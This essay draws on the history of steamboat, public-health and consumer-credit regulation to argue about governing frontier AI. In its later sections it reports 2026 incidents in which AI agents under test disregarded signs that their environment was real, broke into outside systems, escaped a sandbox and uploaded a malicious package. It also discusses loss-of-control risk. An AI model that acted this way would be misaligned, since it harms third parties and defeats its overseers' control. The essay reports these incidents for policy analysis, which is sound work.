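# Lessons from steam power, public health and consumer finance for governing transformative AI

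## The three histories and how to compare them with AI

Over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, governments in Britain and the United States learned to regulate steam boilers, threats to public health, and consumer loans, mostly by trial and error and often only after a disaster. Lawmakers and scholars now draw on these histories when they argue about artificial intelligence (AI), especially transformative AI, which would change the economy and society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Much of the argument concerns frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and the companies that build them (frontier developers).

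### Three timelines

Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat on the Hudson in 1807. The first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat came on 9 June 1816, when the *Washington* blew up on a trial run near Marietta, Ohio. *The Future Of An Explosion*, in Invention & Technology, counts another 230 steamboats that exploded over the next three decades, 185 of them on western rivers. Congress passed a safety law in 1838, a much stricter one in 1852, and a third in 1871 that put the inspectors under a central office in Washington, according to Voulgaris's *From Steamboat Inspection Service to U.S. Coast Guard*. Rules for boilers on land came later. An explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905. The state made a set of boiler rules law in 1908, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published the first edition of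 its Boiler Code in 1914, according to Design World.

In public health, Britain acted first at the national level. Parliament passed the Public Health Act in 1848, as cholera spread across Europe, and created a General Board of Health that could set up local boards. Parliament declined to renew the Act after five years, kept a board going from year to year until 1858, and in 1875 divided the whole country into districts, each with a health authority (Fee and Brown, *The Public Health Act of 1848*). In the United States, cities acted before the federal government. New York had a board of health from 1805, and in February 1866, amid reports of another cholera outbreak, the state legislature created a Metropolitan Board of Health that became a model for other cities (CUNY). Federal law banned adulterated and misbranded food and drugs in 1906. From 1938 a manufacturer had to show that a drug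 was safe before selling it, and from 1962 that it worked (Meadows 2006, *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*).

The third history, of consumer finance, begins in the 1910s, when most American states capped interest at 6 or 7 percent a year. As Fleming (2018) explains in *The Long History of "Truth in Lending"*, that was too little for anyone to lend small sums at a profit. Loan sharks served the market instead. The Russell Sage Foundation, a New York philanthropy, drafted a model statute, the Uniform Small Loan Law, which two-thirds of the states eventually passed. In 1968 Congress passed the Truth in Lending Act, which made lenders state the cost of credit. After the financial crisis of 2008, Congress created a national regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which opened in July 2011. People still dispute whether weak consumer protection was a major factor in the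 crisis. Katz and Michel (2017) deny that it was in *Consumer Protection Predates the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation.

### The basic tools

Lawmakers in all three fields used much the same tools. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. A disclosure rule requires a seller to state facts but does not limit what the seller may offer. A technical standard sets out in writing how makers must build a product or how it must perform. Licensing keeps people or firms out of a trade until they qualify, and lets the state withdraw its permission later. Pre-market approval forbids the sale of a product until a regulator has accepted evidence about it. Supervision is the continuing examination of a firm from inside, with access to its private records.

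The tools differ greatly in how much the people using them need to know. A court that awards damages needs to understand one accident that has already happened, while an agency that approves products has to predict how they will affect people who have not used them yet.

### A test for an analogy, tried on a boiler

Analogies for AI are easy to find. Hatz (2025) notes in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that writers have compared it with nuclear fission, the human brain, climate change, the discovery of fire and even a first meeting with aliens. Lawmakers can't tell from these comparisons whether a particular rule would work. For that, they need a stricter test, under which an analogy holds only if whatever made the old rule work is also present for AI.

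Section 9 of the U.S. Steamboat Act of 1852 required inspectors to test the boilers of every passenger steamer before their first use and once a year afterwards. The inspector filled the boiler with water and pumped up the pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler would leak or split, whereas steam would have blown it apart. Congress set a maximum working pressure of 110 pounds per square inch for a new high-pressure boiler 42 inches across, made of good iron plate at least a quarter of an inch thick. Inspectors rated every other high-pressure boiler by comparing its strength with that one. The test pressure had to be one and a half times the working pressure (a ratio of 165 to 110), so a boiler that was to work at 80 pounds had to hold 120 in the test.

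Diameter and thickness matter because the stress in the wall of a thin cylinder is roughly the pressure times the radius, divided by the thickness. For the benchmark boiler, this is 110 × 21 ÷ 0.25, or 9,240 pounds per square inch. A boiler with twice the diameter and the same plate thickness can safely bear only half the pressure. Inspectors could also put one safety valve beyond the crew's control, which made it harder to run the boiler above its rating after the inspectors had gone ashore.

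Explosions fell sharply at first after 1852, according to the econometric study *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, though boilers had been getting safer per person-mile from the beginning. However much the pressure test contributed, it relied on several favorable conditions. Boilers burst when the pressure exceeded what the metal could bear, and a gauge could measure that pressure. The test put the same kind of load on the iron as daily use, but a greater one. Iron usually weakens slowly enough for a yearly check to be informative. Inspectors could also examine a boiler without knowing the builder's secrets.

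Little of this is true of a frontier model. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that researchers and regulators can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart, and predict from public science how it will perform. The most advanced AI models are protected by trade secrecy, and nobody scientifically understands why they work or what abilities will appear as they grow. In one of Hadfield's examples, a model that researchers trained further on insecure computer code wrote insecure code, as expected, but also advised users who were unhappy with a spouse to hire a hitman. An evaluation (a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves) that covered only coding would have missed this. There is no known ratio, like 165 to 110, for predicting a model's behavior in use from its behavior under evaluation.

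So the pressure test fails as an analogy, at least for now, but the rest of section 9 may work better. Owners also had to let an outsider inspect the boat before it carried passengers. That duty depends on much less than the pressure test does, only a right of entry and a penalty for sailing without papers. A legislature could create both for AI. Hadfield's own proposal, a confidential national register of frontier models, is a modest version of this idea. Developers would have to report a model's size, training data, known risks and test results before deploying it, but the model would not have to pass any test.

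### RAND's four technologies

Most published comparisons start with the technology and work towards the rule. The best known is probably *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), written for the research organisation RAND. It compares four technologies on four traits. Vermeer chose these technologies because influential people were already proposing to copy parts of their governance for AI.

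| Trait | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dual use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No (as of the 1970s) |
| High barriers to competing in development | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Nuclear controls were relatively successful. Governments could monitor fissile material, weapons tests and missiles, and only ten states ever acquired the bomb, although dozens could have. The US attempt to control encryption is a warning. The government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but determined users got it anyway. American software firms lost sales abroad, and the deliberately weak "export-grade" versions left security holes that were still turning up in 2023.

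The other two cases depended more on agreement among the people doing the work. The government paid for early internet research and then left the standards to engineers, at a time when few people thought the internet could endanger lives. In the 1970s, biologists voluntarily paused certain genetics experiments until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safeguards in 1975. Vermeer attributes that success to a small community facing a narrow technical question. Later calls for a moratorium on editing human embryos involved more people and harder ethical disputes, and in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies despite those calls.

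Vermeer argues that the best model depends on how AI turns out. If AI is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical assets that governments can monitor, parts of the nuclear model fit, perhaps including an international agency. If the risks are minimal, the internet is the better guide. If AI is dangerous but cheap to build, governments should look to the geneticists' shared norms and be wary of repeating the encryption controls.

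Answers in this form are useful because a policymaker can see which facts to check. The traits are fairly coarse, though. The internet gets a "yes" for controllable physical assets and encryption gets a "no", yet both run on computers and cables. The answers differ because governments were trying to do different things. They could exert some control over the internet through its hardware, whereas the encryption rules had to stop the spread of software and mathematical knowledge. The answers therefore depend on the rules at least as much as on the technologies, which is a good reason to compare rule by rule.

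### The objection that analogies mislead

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, think the usual way of reasoning about AI goes wrong much earlier, in what they call an "analogy trap". Officials treat AI as a familiar type of thing, such as a product, a platform or a piece of infrastructure, because each type comes with existing law. They then notice mainly the harms that law was designed to address. If they treat AI as a platform, they look for violations of individual users' rights, and a gradual change in how a whole society gets its information is hard to bring under any legal claim. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also say that people who treat AI as a general-purpose technology, like steam or electricity, tend to regulate its uses one at a time, after developers have settled what the system can do. *The Digital Gorilla* instead proposes treating some advanced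 AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises.

They concede that institutions normally learn by analogy, often successfully. Hatz defends the practice more strongly. After reviewing 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, Hatz found that many uses of the comparison did not depend on the two fields being alike. It gave writers concepts for describing rivalry between states, made ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and provided warnings. It is also useful to learn why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

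The objection seems right about classification, because deciding that AI *is* a product settles many questions without examining them. It has less force against comparing single rules, which doesn't require AI to be a boiler or a loan. It also isn't always a mistake for one thing to fall under several bodies of law. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues offer Bitcoin as a parallel case of confusion, because American authorities treat it as property for tax and as a commodity for trading. But collecting tax and regulating trading are different jobs, and it isn't obvious that they need the same classification.

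Someone who has just read about boilers will look for AI harms that resemble explosions, which are sudden and easy to count, and may miss slower ones. This is one reason to study public health and consumer finance as well as steam, since bad drains and bad loans did much of their damage gradually.

### Why consumer credit belongs in the comparison

Consumer credit still looks like the odd one out. A loan is more a set of contracts and data systems than a machine: the terms, the payment records, and the lender's methods for deciding who gets the money. American reformers regulated it as such. *Bringing "Honest Capital" to Poor Borrowers* (Carruthers, Guinnane and Lee, 2012) lists the core features of the Uniform Small Loan Law, none of which concerns a physical object. A lender who wanted to charge more than the banks' legal rate needed a licence and had to post a bond. The lender could then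 charge at most 3.5 percent a month, with no extra fees. Lenders also had to keep records that an official could inspect and give every borrower a written memorandum of the transaction.

Vermeer found that governments have far more trouble controlling knowledge and software than physical objects, and a frontier model is a file that people can copy. Consumer credit is a useful comparison because states held lenders accountable through their licences and books, without needing an object to seize. Frontier developers also have offices, customers and records.

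Credit was also among the first areas where the law regulated automated decisions. Hadfield describes the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since May 2018, as perhaps the first regulation of AI. Organisations that use automated systems for decisions such as granting credit must give the people affected "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The test from the boiler case applies here too. Licensing worked on lenders whom officials could find, but loan sharks who stayed hidden escaped it. Some developers release models with open weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters without going through a company. The credit analogy may therefore hold while a firm sells access to its model, but fail once the weights are public.

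## Finding out what causes the harm

In 1852 Congress ordered a yearly pressure test for boilers. The test relied on the fact that ordinary steam pressure, rising slowly, can burst a boiler, which had been in dispute twenty years earlier. In January 1829 the editor of the *Journal of the Franklin Institute*, the magazine of a Philadelphia society for mechanics and inventors, admitted that even scientific men didn't agree on why boilers exploded, and some of them suspected hydrogen. If they had been right, the test, which involved pumping a boiler full of cold water, would have done little to prevent explosions.

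### The Franklin Institute's experiments

In February 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis and killed perhaps 60 people. The House of Representatives asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to look into boiler accidents. According to *Invention & Technology*, Ingham hired two investigators, but steamboat owners and officers refused to help them. The Franklin Institute had meanwhile set up its own committee, which couldn't afford experiments and was planning to send questionnaires. Ingham read about the committee in a newspaper and offered it money. Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, drew up a list of experiments costing about $1,500, and the Treasury paid. Historians usually count this as the first federal grant for scientific research.

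Bache's committee had many theories to test, and *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) lists the popular ones. Some people thought that water in an overheated boiler split into its elements and that the hydrogen then exploded, and witnesses had reported a mysterious blue flame. According to the "flash" theory, cold water that met hot metal turned into steam too quickly for any safety valve to release it. Others blamed electricity, bad iron, or too little water in the boiler. Boilers often ran low on water at landings because the pump worked only while the engine was turning. Passengers who crowded to one side made this worse by tipping the boat, so that water ran from the higher boilers into the lower ones and left the flues (pipes that carried hot gas through the boiler) dry.

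The committee built two small boilers. One was a glass cylinder, 14 inches long and 8 inches across, in which the experimenters could watch the water boil. The other was iron, three feet long and a foot across, and sat in a brick furnace. Both had thermometers and gauges. For the more violent tests, the committee used an abandoned quarry outside Philadelphia, where it gradually fed steam into boilers until they burst.

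The hydrogen theory failed because water did not decompose inside the boiler. The quarry tests disproved a common belief among western steamboat men that only a sudden jump in pressure could cause an explosion. The committee also injected water into a boiler full of very hot, dry steam. The pressure fell further as they added more water, whereas one version of the flash theory implied that it would rise sharply.

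Invention & Technology goes too far in treating this last result as a refutation of the whole flash theory. Walter Johnson, the committee's chemist, plunged red-hot iron into water and measured the steam that came off. By Bernhardt's account, Johnson found that every nine pounds of red-hot iron would add a pound of steam to a boiler, and calculated that the pressure could reach 906 pounds per square inch. So water washing back over red-hot flues was dangerous, even though water hitting hot steam was harmless. The committee also found that metal weakens if it is repeatedly heated and cooled with no water against it. Both findings supported the engineers who feared low water, though these engineers were often wrong about why it was dangerous.

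Knowing the cause still didn't give the government a good remedy. Bernhardt argues that from 1831 Bache was steering the experiments towards one invention, an alarm containing a metal alloy that would melt when the boiler got too hot. The committee never said this, and Bernhardt infers it from the choice of experiments. In the 1850s the Treasury had the Evans safety guard, a device derived from Bache's, installed on hundreds of steamboats. Engineers hated it, and apparently it did not work well. The Institute itself had discovered one of the problems. Steam pressure could squeeze some of the metals out of the alloy and make it less reliable, so Bache enclosed the alloy in a tube.

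### How slowly the findings spread

The Institute sent Congress its reports on explosions in 1836 and on boiler metals in 1837. Bache gave legislators a 48-page general report that turned the science into recommendations and a draft bill of twenty sections. Mashaw (2008), in *Administration and "The Democracy"*, finds that the draft contained all the technical provisions that became law in 1852. But Congress left nearly all of them out of its first steamboat law, in 1838, which required inspectors only to find that boilers were "fit for use".

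Even in 1852 Congress took only some of the Institute's advice. The Institute had wanted inspectors to test boilers at three times their normal working pressure. Congress halved that, and Mashaw can find no scientific evidence for the change. France had regulated boilers since 1823, with rules that Mashaw considers more sophisticated than the American law of 1852, and Congress could have read them in translation in the Institute's journal.

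The people who ran the boilers learned even less. Apart from the instalments in the journal, only 500 copies of the Institute's report were printed. In 1848 the Commissioner of Patents, Edmund Burke, made a new study of explosions that included long extracts from the Institute's work, and 10,000 copies of it were printed in 1849. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* calls 1849 "arguably a watershed" in popular understanding of explosions. That may be right, but the paper's statistical tests show no significant break in explosion rates at 1848 or 1850.

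Printing more pamphlets on explosions could not make engineers read them. In December 1850 the *Knoxville* blew up at a New Orleans wharf. Bernhardt quotes a captain on a neighboring boat, who wrote that a boy had come aboard the *Knoxville* that day selling such a pamphlet, and that the engineer had sent him away, saying that he understood his business and had no use for such books.

Experiments in a quarry also could not show whether steamboats were getting safer or more dangerous. Anyone could count the explosions reported in newspapers, but judging the trend also required knowing how many people travelled and how far, which nobody had recorded. Louis Hunter, the leading historian of the western steamboats, was still complaining about this in 1949, and economists did not publish estimates of the missing mileage until the 1970s.

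### Snow's comparison of two water companies

John Snow, a London physician, had both parts of the calculation. He believed people caught cholera by swallowing something that came from the bowels of earlier victims, often in their drinking water. In much of south London, two companies sold water in the same streets, sometimes to adjacent houses. The Southwark and Vauxhall Company took its water from the Thames at Battersea, where the river carried London's sewage. In 1852, two years before cholera returned, the Lambeth Company moved its intake from a similarly polluted part of the river to Thames Ditton, upstream of the city's sewers.

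This was very close to a controlled experiment. About 300,000 people, rich and poor, lived where the two companies' pipes mingled, and most of them had not chosen their water with cholera in mind. Snow got the addresses of cholera victims from the General Register Office and went door to door to ask which company supplied each house. Many tenants didn't know because their landlord paid the bill, so Snow tested a sample of their water with silver nitrate, which turns salty water cloudy. The two supplies were easy to tell apart because the Southwark and Vauxhall water held about 38 grains of salt per gallon and the Lambeth water about one.

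For the number of houses that each company supplied, Snow used figures that the companies had given to Parliament. These are the results for the first seven weeks of the epidemic, from Snow's *On the Mode of Communication of Cholera* (1855):

| Water supply | Houses | Cholera deaths | Deaths per 10,000 houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwark and Vauxhall | 40,046 | 1,263 | 315 |
| Lambeth | 26,107 | 98 | 37 |
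| Rest of London | 256,423 | 1,422 | 55 |

(Snow printed the last rate as 59, but the houses and deaths in the table give 55.)

The Southwark and Vauxhall rate was more than eight times the Lambeth rate. This may exaggerate the effect of the water, because houses differ in how many people they hold, and the totals include streets that only one company served, which may have differed in other ways. In 1856 John Simon, medical officer to the General Board of Health, published a comparison for the whole epidemic that used estimates of population instead of houses. He found 130 deaths per 10,000 people among Southwark and Vauxhall's customers and 37 among Lambeth's, a ratio of about three and a half, which is still very large. In the epidemic of 1848–49, when both companies were selling dirty water, he found rates of 118 for Southwark and Vauxhall and 125 for Lambeth. It is hard to explain this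 reversal without the water.

Snow did all this without knowing what the poison was. Few scientists accepted that a bacterium caused cholera until Robert Koch's work in the 1880s. But to choose a rule, a government needed to know only how the disease spread, and Snow had shown that. His evidence didn't persuade the authorities at the time. A scientific committee of the General Board of Health examined his explanation of another outbreak, around a pump in Broad Street, and said in 1855 that it saw no reason to accept it.

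### Chadwick's drains and the usefulness of a wrong theory

Most officials preferred the theory of miasma, which held that disease came from the foul air given off by rotting matter. Edwin Chadwick, the civil servant whose 1842 report on the living conditions of the labouring population did much to bring about the Public Health Act, believed it completely. He told a parliamentary committee in 1846 that "all smell is, if it be intense, immediate acute disease". So the remedy was to get filth away from houses quickly, with piped water and well-flushed drains.

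Chadwick was wrong about what caused cholera, but a town that built drains and kept its water clean was still safer. Luckily, the filth that smelled also carried the disease, so removing it to get rid of the smell removed the infection too. Similarly, an engineer who kept the water in a steam boiler from running low was doing the right thing whether he feared hydrogen, flashing steam or weakened iron.

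The miasma theory did harm where bad smells and infection had different sources. People who feared the air in the streets had less reason to worry about where the drains emptied. During the epidemic of 1848–49, London's sewer commissioners, including Chadwick, flushed the sewers into the Thames, from which many Londoners drank. The theory also threatened businesses that smelled bad but did not spread disease. In 1855 Snow told a parliamentary committee that trades such as bone-boiling did not cause epidemics, and the medical journal *The Lancet* ridiculed him for it.

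So a wrong theory can yield a useful rule when the rule acts on something that reliably accompanies the real cause. A legislator who isn't sure of the cause can look for a measure that makes sense under several of the competing theories, and should be especially suspicious of one that makes sense under only one, as flushing sewers into a drinking supply did.

### Seeing harm in thousands of loans

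Cholera and boiler explosions killed people visibly, but unfair lending is harder to notice. When a bank unfairly refuses someone a mortgage, that person may have no way to tell, because the refusal looks the same as a justified one. The pattern appears only when someone compares thousands of applications.

In 1975 Congress passed the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, largely because of complaints that banks were refusing to lend in certain city neighborhoods. At first lenders had to report only where they made their loans. From 1990 the data also covered individual applications, including the lender's decision and the applicant's race, sex and income. The figures showed that lenders turned down black and Hispanic applicants more than twice as often as white ones. Lenders reasonably replied that the data left out credit histories and other things that loan officers consider.

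Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston tried to settle the matter by collecting 38 more pieces of information from lenders on each of about 3,000 applications. Munnell and colleagues (1996) reported in *Mortgage Lending in Boston* that lenders had refused 28 percent of the minority applicants and 10 percent of the white ones. Once the economists took the extra information into account, the gap of 18 percentage points shrank to about 8. Critics attacked the quality of the data, and the argument went on for years. The public figures could not prove discrimination, but because of them the Boston economists knew where to look and had a reason to ask for the private files.

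The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau added another source by taking complaints from the public from the start. It opened a searchable database of them in 2012. Complaints arrive quickly and can reveal problems that officials didn't think to ask about, but they are a very uneven sample. A big bank will attract more of them simply because it has more customers, which is the same problem as the missing mileage for steamboats. People can also complain only about what they notice.

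The Wells Fargo scandal shows how much harm can go undetected. In September 2016 the bureau fined the bank $100 million because employees, under pressure to meet sales targets, had secretly opened accounts in customers' names. Some customers had noticed odd fees or cards they hadn't asked for, and reporters and the Los Angeles city attorney had been pursuing the story for years. But the estimate that customers may not have authorized more than two million accounts came from an analysis of the bank's own records.

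### What outsiders can learn about AI

Frontier AI developers evaluate their own models and publish some of the results. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute also test some models. These evaluations are AI's closest equivalent to the Philadelphia quarry tests, because they try to provoke failures before the public encounters them. Volunteers and researchers also collect reports of things that have already gone wrong, for example in the AI Incident Database. The database draws heavily on the press, so, like a complaint file, it is biased towards harms that somebody noticed. California now requires frontier developers to report the most serious incidents to the state.

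In 2026 some of the tests caused incidents. Between 30 July and 9 September Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed four cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

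In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic attributes the incidents both to people configuring the tests wrongly and to bad behavior by the models, which discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, which do not include one that British government testers reported.

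As with boilers, people can blame either the machine or the engineer when an AI system causes harm. Which explanation is right matters a good deal in the long run, since better set-ups won't fix a reckless model, but it matters less for an immediate rule. Keeping test machines off the public internet, and having a second person check that they are, makes sense on either explanation, so a government can adopt these measures before the argument about causes is settled.

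The weaker point is who investigated. Several members of the Franklin Institute's committee made engines or iron for a living, so the committee was not disinterested. But it published its methods, and any rival with a furnace and a quarry could have repeated the test by bursting another boiler. Outsiders who doubt Anthropic's account of what its models did can't check it in a comparable way unless the company shows them the records.

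Anthropic did let an outsider study how far AI is speeding up AI research. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR concluded that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

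The published assessment lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying that it could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable concern for anyone worried that AI progress is outrunning everyone's ability to control it. But the redactions leave the public with METR's conclusion and little of the evidence that persuaded METR.

The comparison with steam fails here. When the *Helen McGregor* blew up, everyone on the Memphis waterfront knew, and owners who wouldn't talk to the Treasury's investigators could not hide the wreck. The 2026 break-ins are the closest parallel, because they affected other organisations, which might have noticed something even if Anthropic had kept quiet. A doubling in the pace of research at one company has no victims to report it and leaves no wreckage, so the evidence is in the firm's files, as it was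 at Wells Fargo.

Snow relied on two sets of records that the government had required for other purposes, the register of deaths and the water companies' returns of the houses they supplied. Because Snow printed the numbers, a reader today can find the error in the last row of the table. Nobody can check METR's estimate this way from the published version. As a compromise, an AI regulator with powers like those of a bank supervisor could read what Anthropic redacted without revealing it to the company's competitors.

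## When to regulate and what to cover

Congress had the Franklin Institute's findings by 1837 but did not use most of them until 1852, so ignorance explains only part of the delay in regulating steamboats. In both 1838 and 1852, Congress passed a steamboat law within weeks of a widely reported disaster. Waiting for a disaster before regulating works much better for some dangers than for others, and a law passed in time can still cover the wrong things.

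### Disasters and the laws that followed

The *Aetna* blew up in New York Harbor in May 1824 and killed more than a third of the 34 people aboard. Steamboats had been exploding for eight years, but mostly on western rivers, far from the big newspapers. This time the House of Representatives discussed banning high-pressure engines. According to Invention & Technology, the session was nearly over and members knew almost nothing about boilers, so the proposal failed. After the *Helen McGregor* explosion in 1830, the House got as far as ordering an investigation.

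On 25 April 1838, the boilers of the *Moselle*, which held the record for the fastest trip between Cincinnati and St. Louis, exploded moments after it had picked up passengers near Cincinnati. The Senate had passed a steamboat bill in January, at President Van Buren's urging, but the House had refused to pass it. After the explosion the House relented, and the bill became law on 7 July. Fourteen years later, the *Henry Clay* caught fire on the Hudson after racing a rival, with about 500 passengers and only two lifeboats. Congress passed the much stricter second Act 33 days later.

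| Disaster | Deaths | What Congress did | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Aetna*, May 1824 | At least 12 | Discussed a ban on high-pressure engines | No law |
| *Helen McGregor*, February 1830 | Perhaps 60 | Ordered an investigation | Under three months |
| *Moselle*, April 1838 | 150 or more | Passed the first Act | 73 days |
| *Henry Clay*, July 1852 | At least 70 | Passed the second Act | 33 days |
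| *Sultana*, April 1865 | Perhaps 1,700 | Passed the third Act | Nearly six years |

The death toll of a steamboat disaster is a poor guide to how fast Congress acted. The explosion of the *Sultana*, full of Union soldiers just released from Confederate prison camps, was the worst maritime disaster in American history. But it happened twelve days after Abraham Lincoln's death, when newspapers had plenty of other news to cover. The boat was also carrying several times its legal limit of passengers, so the obvious failure was in enforcing the law.

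In both 1838 and 1852, the U.S. Congress had an existing text to work from. The Act of 1852 was too long and technical to draft in 33 days, but its main provisions had been in the Franklin Institute's draft bill since the 1830s. Members of Congress had also tried to amend the 1838 Act in the meantime, for example with a bill in January 1844 that would have set qualifications for engineers on high-pressure boats. The drug law of 1938 had similarly been stuck in Congress for years before a medicine called elixir sulfanilamide killed more than a hundred people.

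### How long the laws took

Congress passed its first steamboat law 22 years after the first deadly explosion in 1816, its second after 36 years and its third after 55. By contrast, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4, and Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025, just over 14 months after Claude 3. At those rates, 22 years would cover about nine generations of OpenAI's models or eighteen of Anthropic's.

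Counting from 1816 is a little unfair to Congress, because there were few steamboats then and one explosion was weak evidence of a wider problem. Measured from 1830, when explosions had become common, the first law took eight years and the second took 22. Even eight years would span several generations of AI models.

Steamboats also changed slowly enough for a late law to be useful. The high-pressure boilers of 1852 were much like those of 1830, so the Institute's advice still applied, although people had died because of the delay. If a legislature took 22 years to pass a law about today's AI models, those models would probably no longer be in use.

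Some of the reasons for the delay had little to do with evidence. In *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), Sandukas lists opposition from steamboat owners, disagreement about the causes of explosions and, most seriously, doubts about whether the Constitution let Congress interfere. Many people also thought that owners' self-interest would make a law unnecessary. The Treasury Secretary said roughly this in 1825, and the Senate Committee on Commerce was still answering the argument in March 1840. The argument was weak because, although owners lost their boats in explosions, a reputation for speed sold tickets, and passengers could not inspect the boiler before buying a ticket.

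### Harms that leave a second chance

A society can learn from disasters only if it survives each one and sees enough of them to notice a pattern. Boiler explosions met both conditions. Between 1825 and 1830, 42 explosions killed about 273 people, according to the historian John Burke's figures, cited in Frazier's *America's Forgotten Secret to Innovation*. In December 1840, J. P. Van Tyne gave Congress *Steamboat Accidents, Loss of Life, &c*, a list of accidents to American steam vessels since 1830. Explosions were frequent enough that people could test a theory about them against a new case within a few months.

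When a harm is rare and enormous, people learn very little by waiting. Suppose a catastrophe has the same chance of happening every year, and ten years have passed without one. If the yearly chance were 26 percent, that would still happen about one time in twenty (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). So at the usual 95 percent standard, ten quiet years rule out only yearly risks above about 26 percent. For a catastrophe such as a pandemic, a yearly risk below that could still be far too high.

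Many AI harms resemble boiler explosions in this respect. Bad medical advice, fraud and wrongful refusals of credit happen repeatedly, and society survives them, although victims may not notice the cause. The same has been true so far of the break-ins of 2026. In July, agents built by OpenAI escaped their sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI 2026). LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* also describes a May incident at RubyGems, which distributes software packages, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. It warns that such incidents could go unreported in Europe if regulators read the reporting duty narrowly. Society could then survive these harms repeatedly without learning from them.

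Other harms could be too catastrophic and irreversible for anyone to learn from failure. *The Essential Convergence*, a 2026 report on extreme AI risks, makes this argument about cyber escalation, biological threats and loss of human control over AI, as Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) explains. Cyberattacks only partly fit this group, because most are small and frequent. They may even provide warnings about loss of control, since an agent that escapes a test environment is doing on a small scale what people fear on a large one. A small, harmless version of an engineered pandemic is harder to imagine.

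### The dispute over acting early

Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, thinks the United States was right to let people try steamboats before regulating them. Frazier's paper, published in June 2026 by the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, recommends the same sequence for AI. Companies should first build and spread the technology. Governments should then address proven harms with narrow rules that they can revise, and extend the rules that work to the rest of the country.

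The benefits of trying first were large. Freight going upstream from New Orleans to Louisville cost $5.00 per hundred pounds in 1815 and 25 cents in 1860, and the journey shrank from almost three weeks to less than one. Much of the improvement came from trial and error. The first boats had hulls like those of seagoing ships, and operators learned that the western rivers needed a very different design. A cautious regulator in 1815 might well have insisted on the seagoing hull. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* found that boilers were also getting safer per person-mile before any effective law. And people kept off steamboats would have used other transport, which was also dangerous. Frazier notes that horses were still causing 16.9 deaths a year for every 10,000 horse-drawn vehicles in Chicago in 1916.

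Frazier admits that Congress's handling of steamboats led to a "sizable, avoidable death count", and offers two explanations that both seem wrong. The first is that the Institute's research never reached Congress, but the Institute sent Congress both its reports and a draft bill. The second is that the 1838 Act regulated engineers instead of boilers, but the Act told district judges to appoint people to inspect "the boilers and machinery". The problem was that these inspectors had no standard to apply and, as Frazier points out, captains paid their fees.

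By 1838 Congress had proof of harm, evidence about its cause and a detailed remedy, but Frazier's sequence still stalled for fourteen years. Waiting for proof makes sense only if somebody has to act once there is proof. Frazier's best suggestion is that an expiry date and a measure of success in the 1838 Act would have forced Congress to revisit it sooner.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a different case against early restrictions in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly and trust them with important decisions only after they have done well at minor ones. For example, a robot that stole paperclips when asked to get them quickly would not be trusted to run a factory.

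Narayanan and Kapoor also think the evidence for the worst outcomes is too weak to justify restricting anyone's freedom. They call a risk speculative when nobody knows whether it is zero and further research could settle the question. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was already either on course to hit or not, and more measurements settled which. They put catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system does enormous damage by pursuing goals its makers never intended, in the same category. They argue that a liberal state should not limit what people may do because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and should instead collect evidence and make society more resilient.

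A second essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), gives an example of how early restrictions can overreach. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. Most people would now agree that the first draft went too far.

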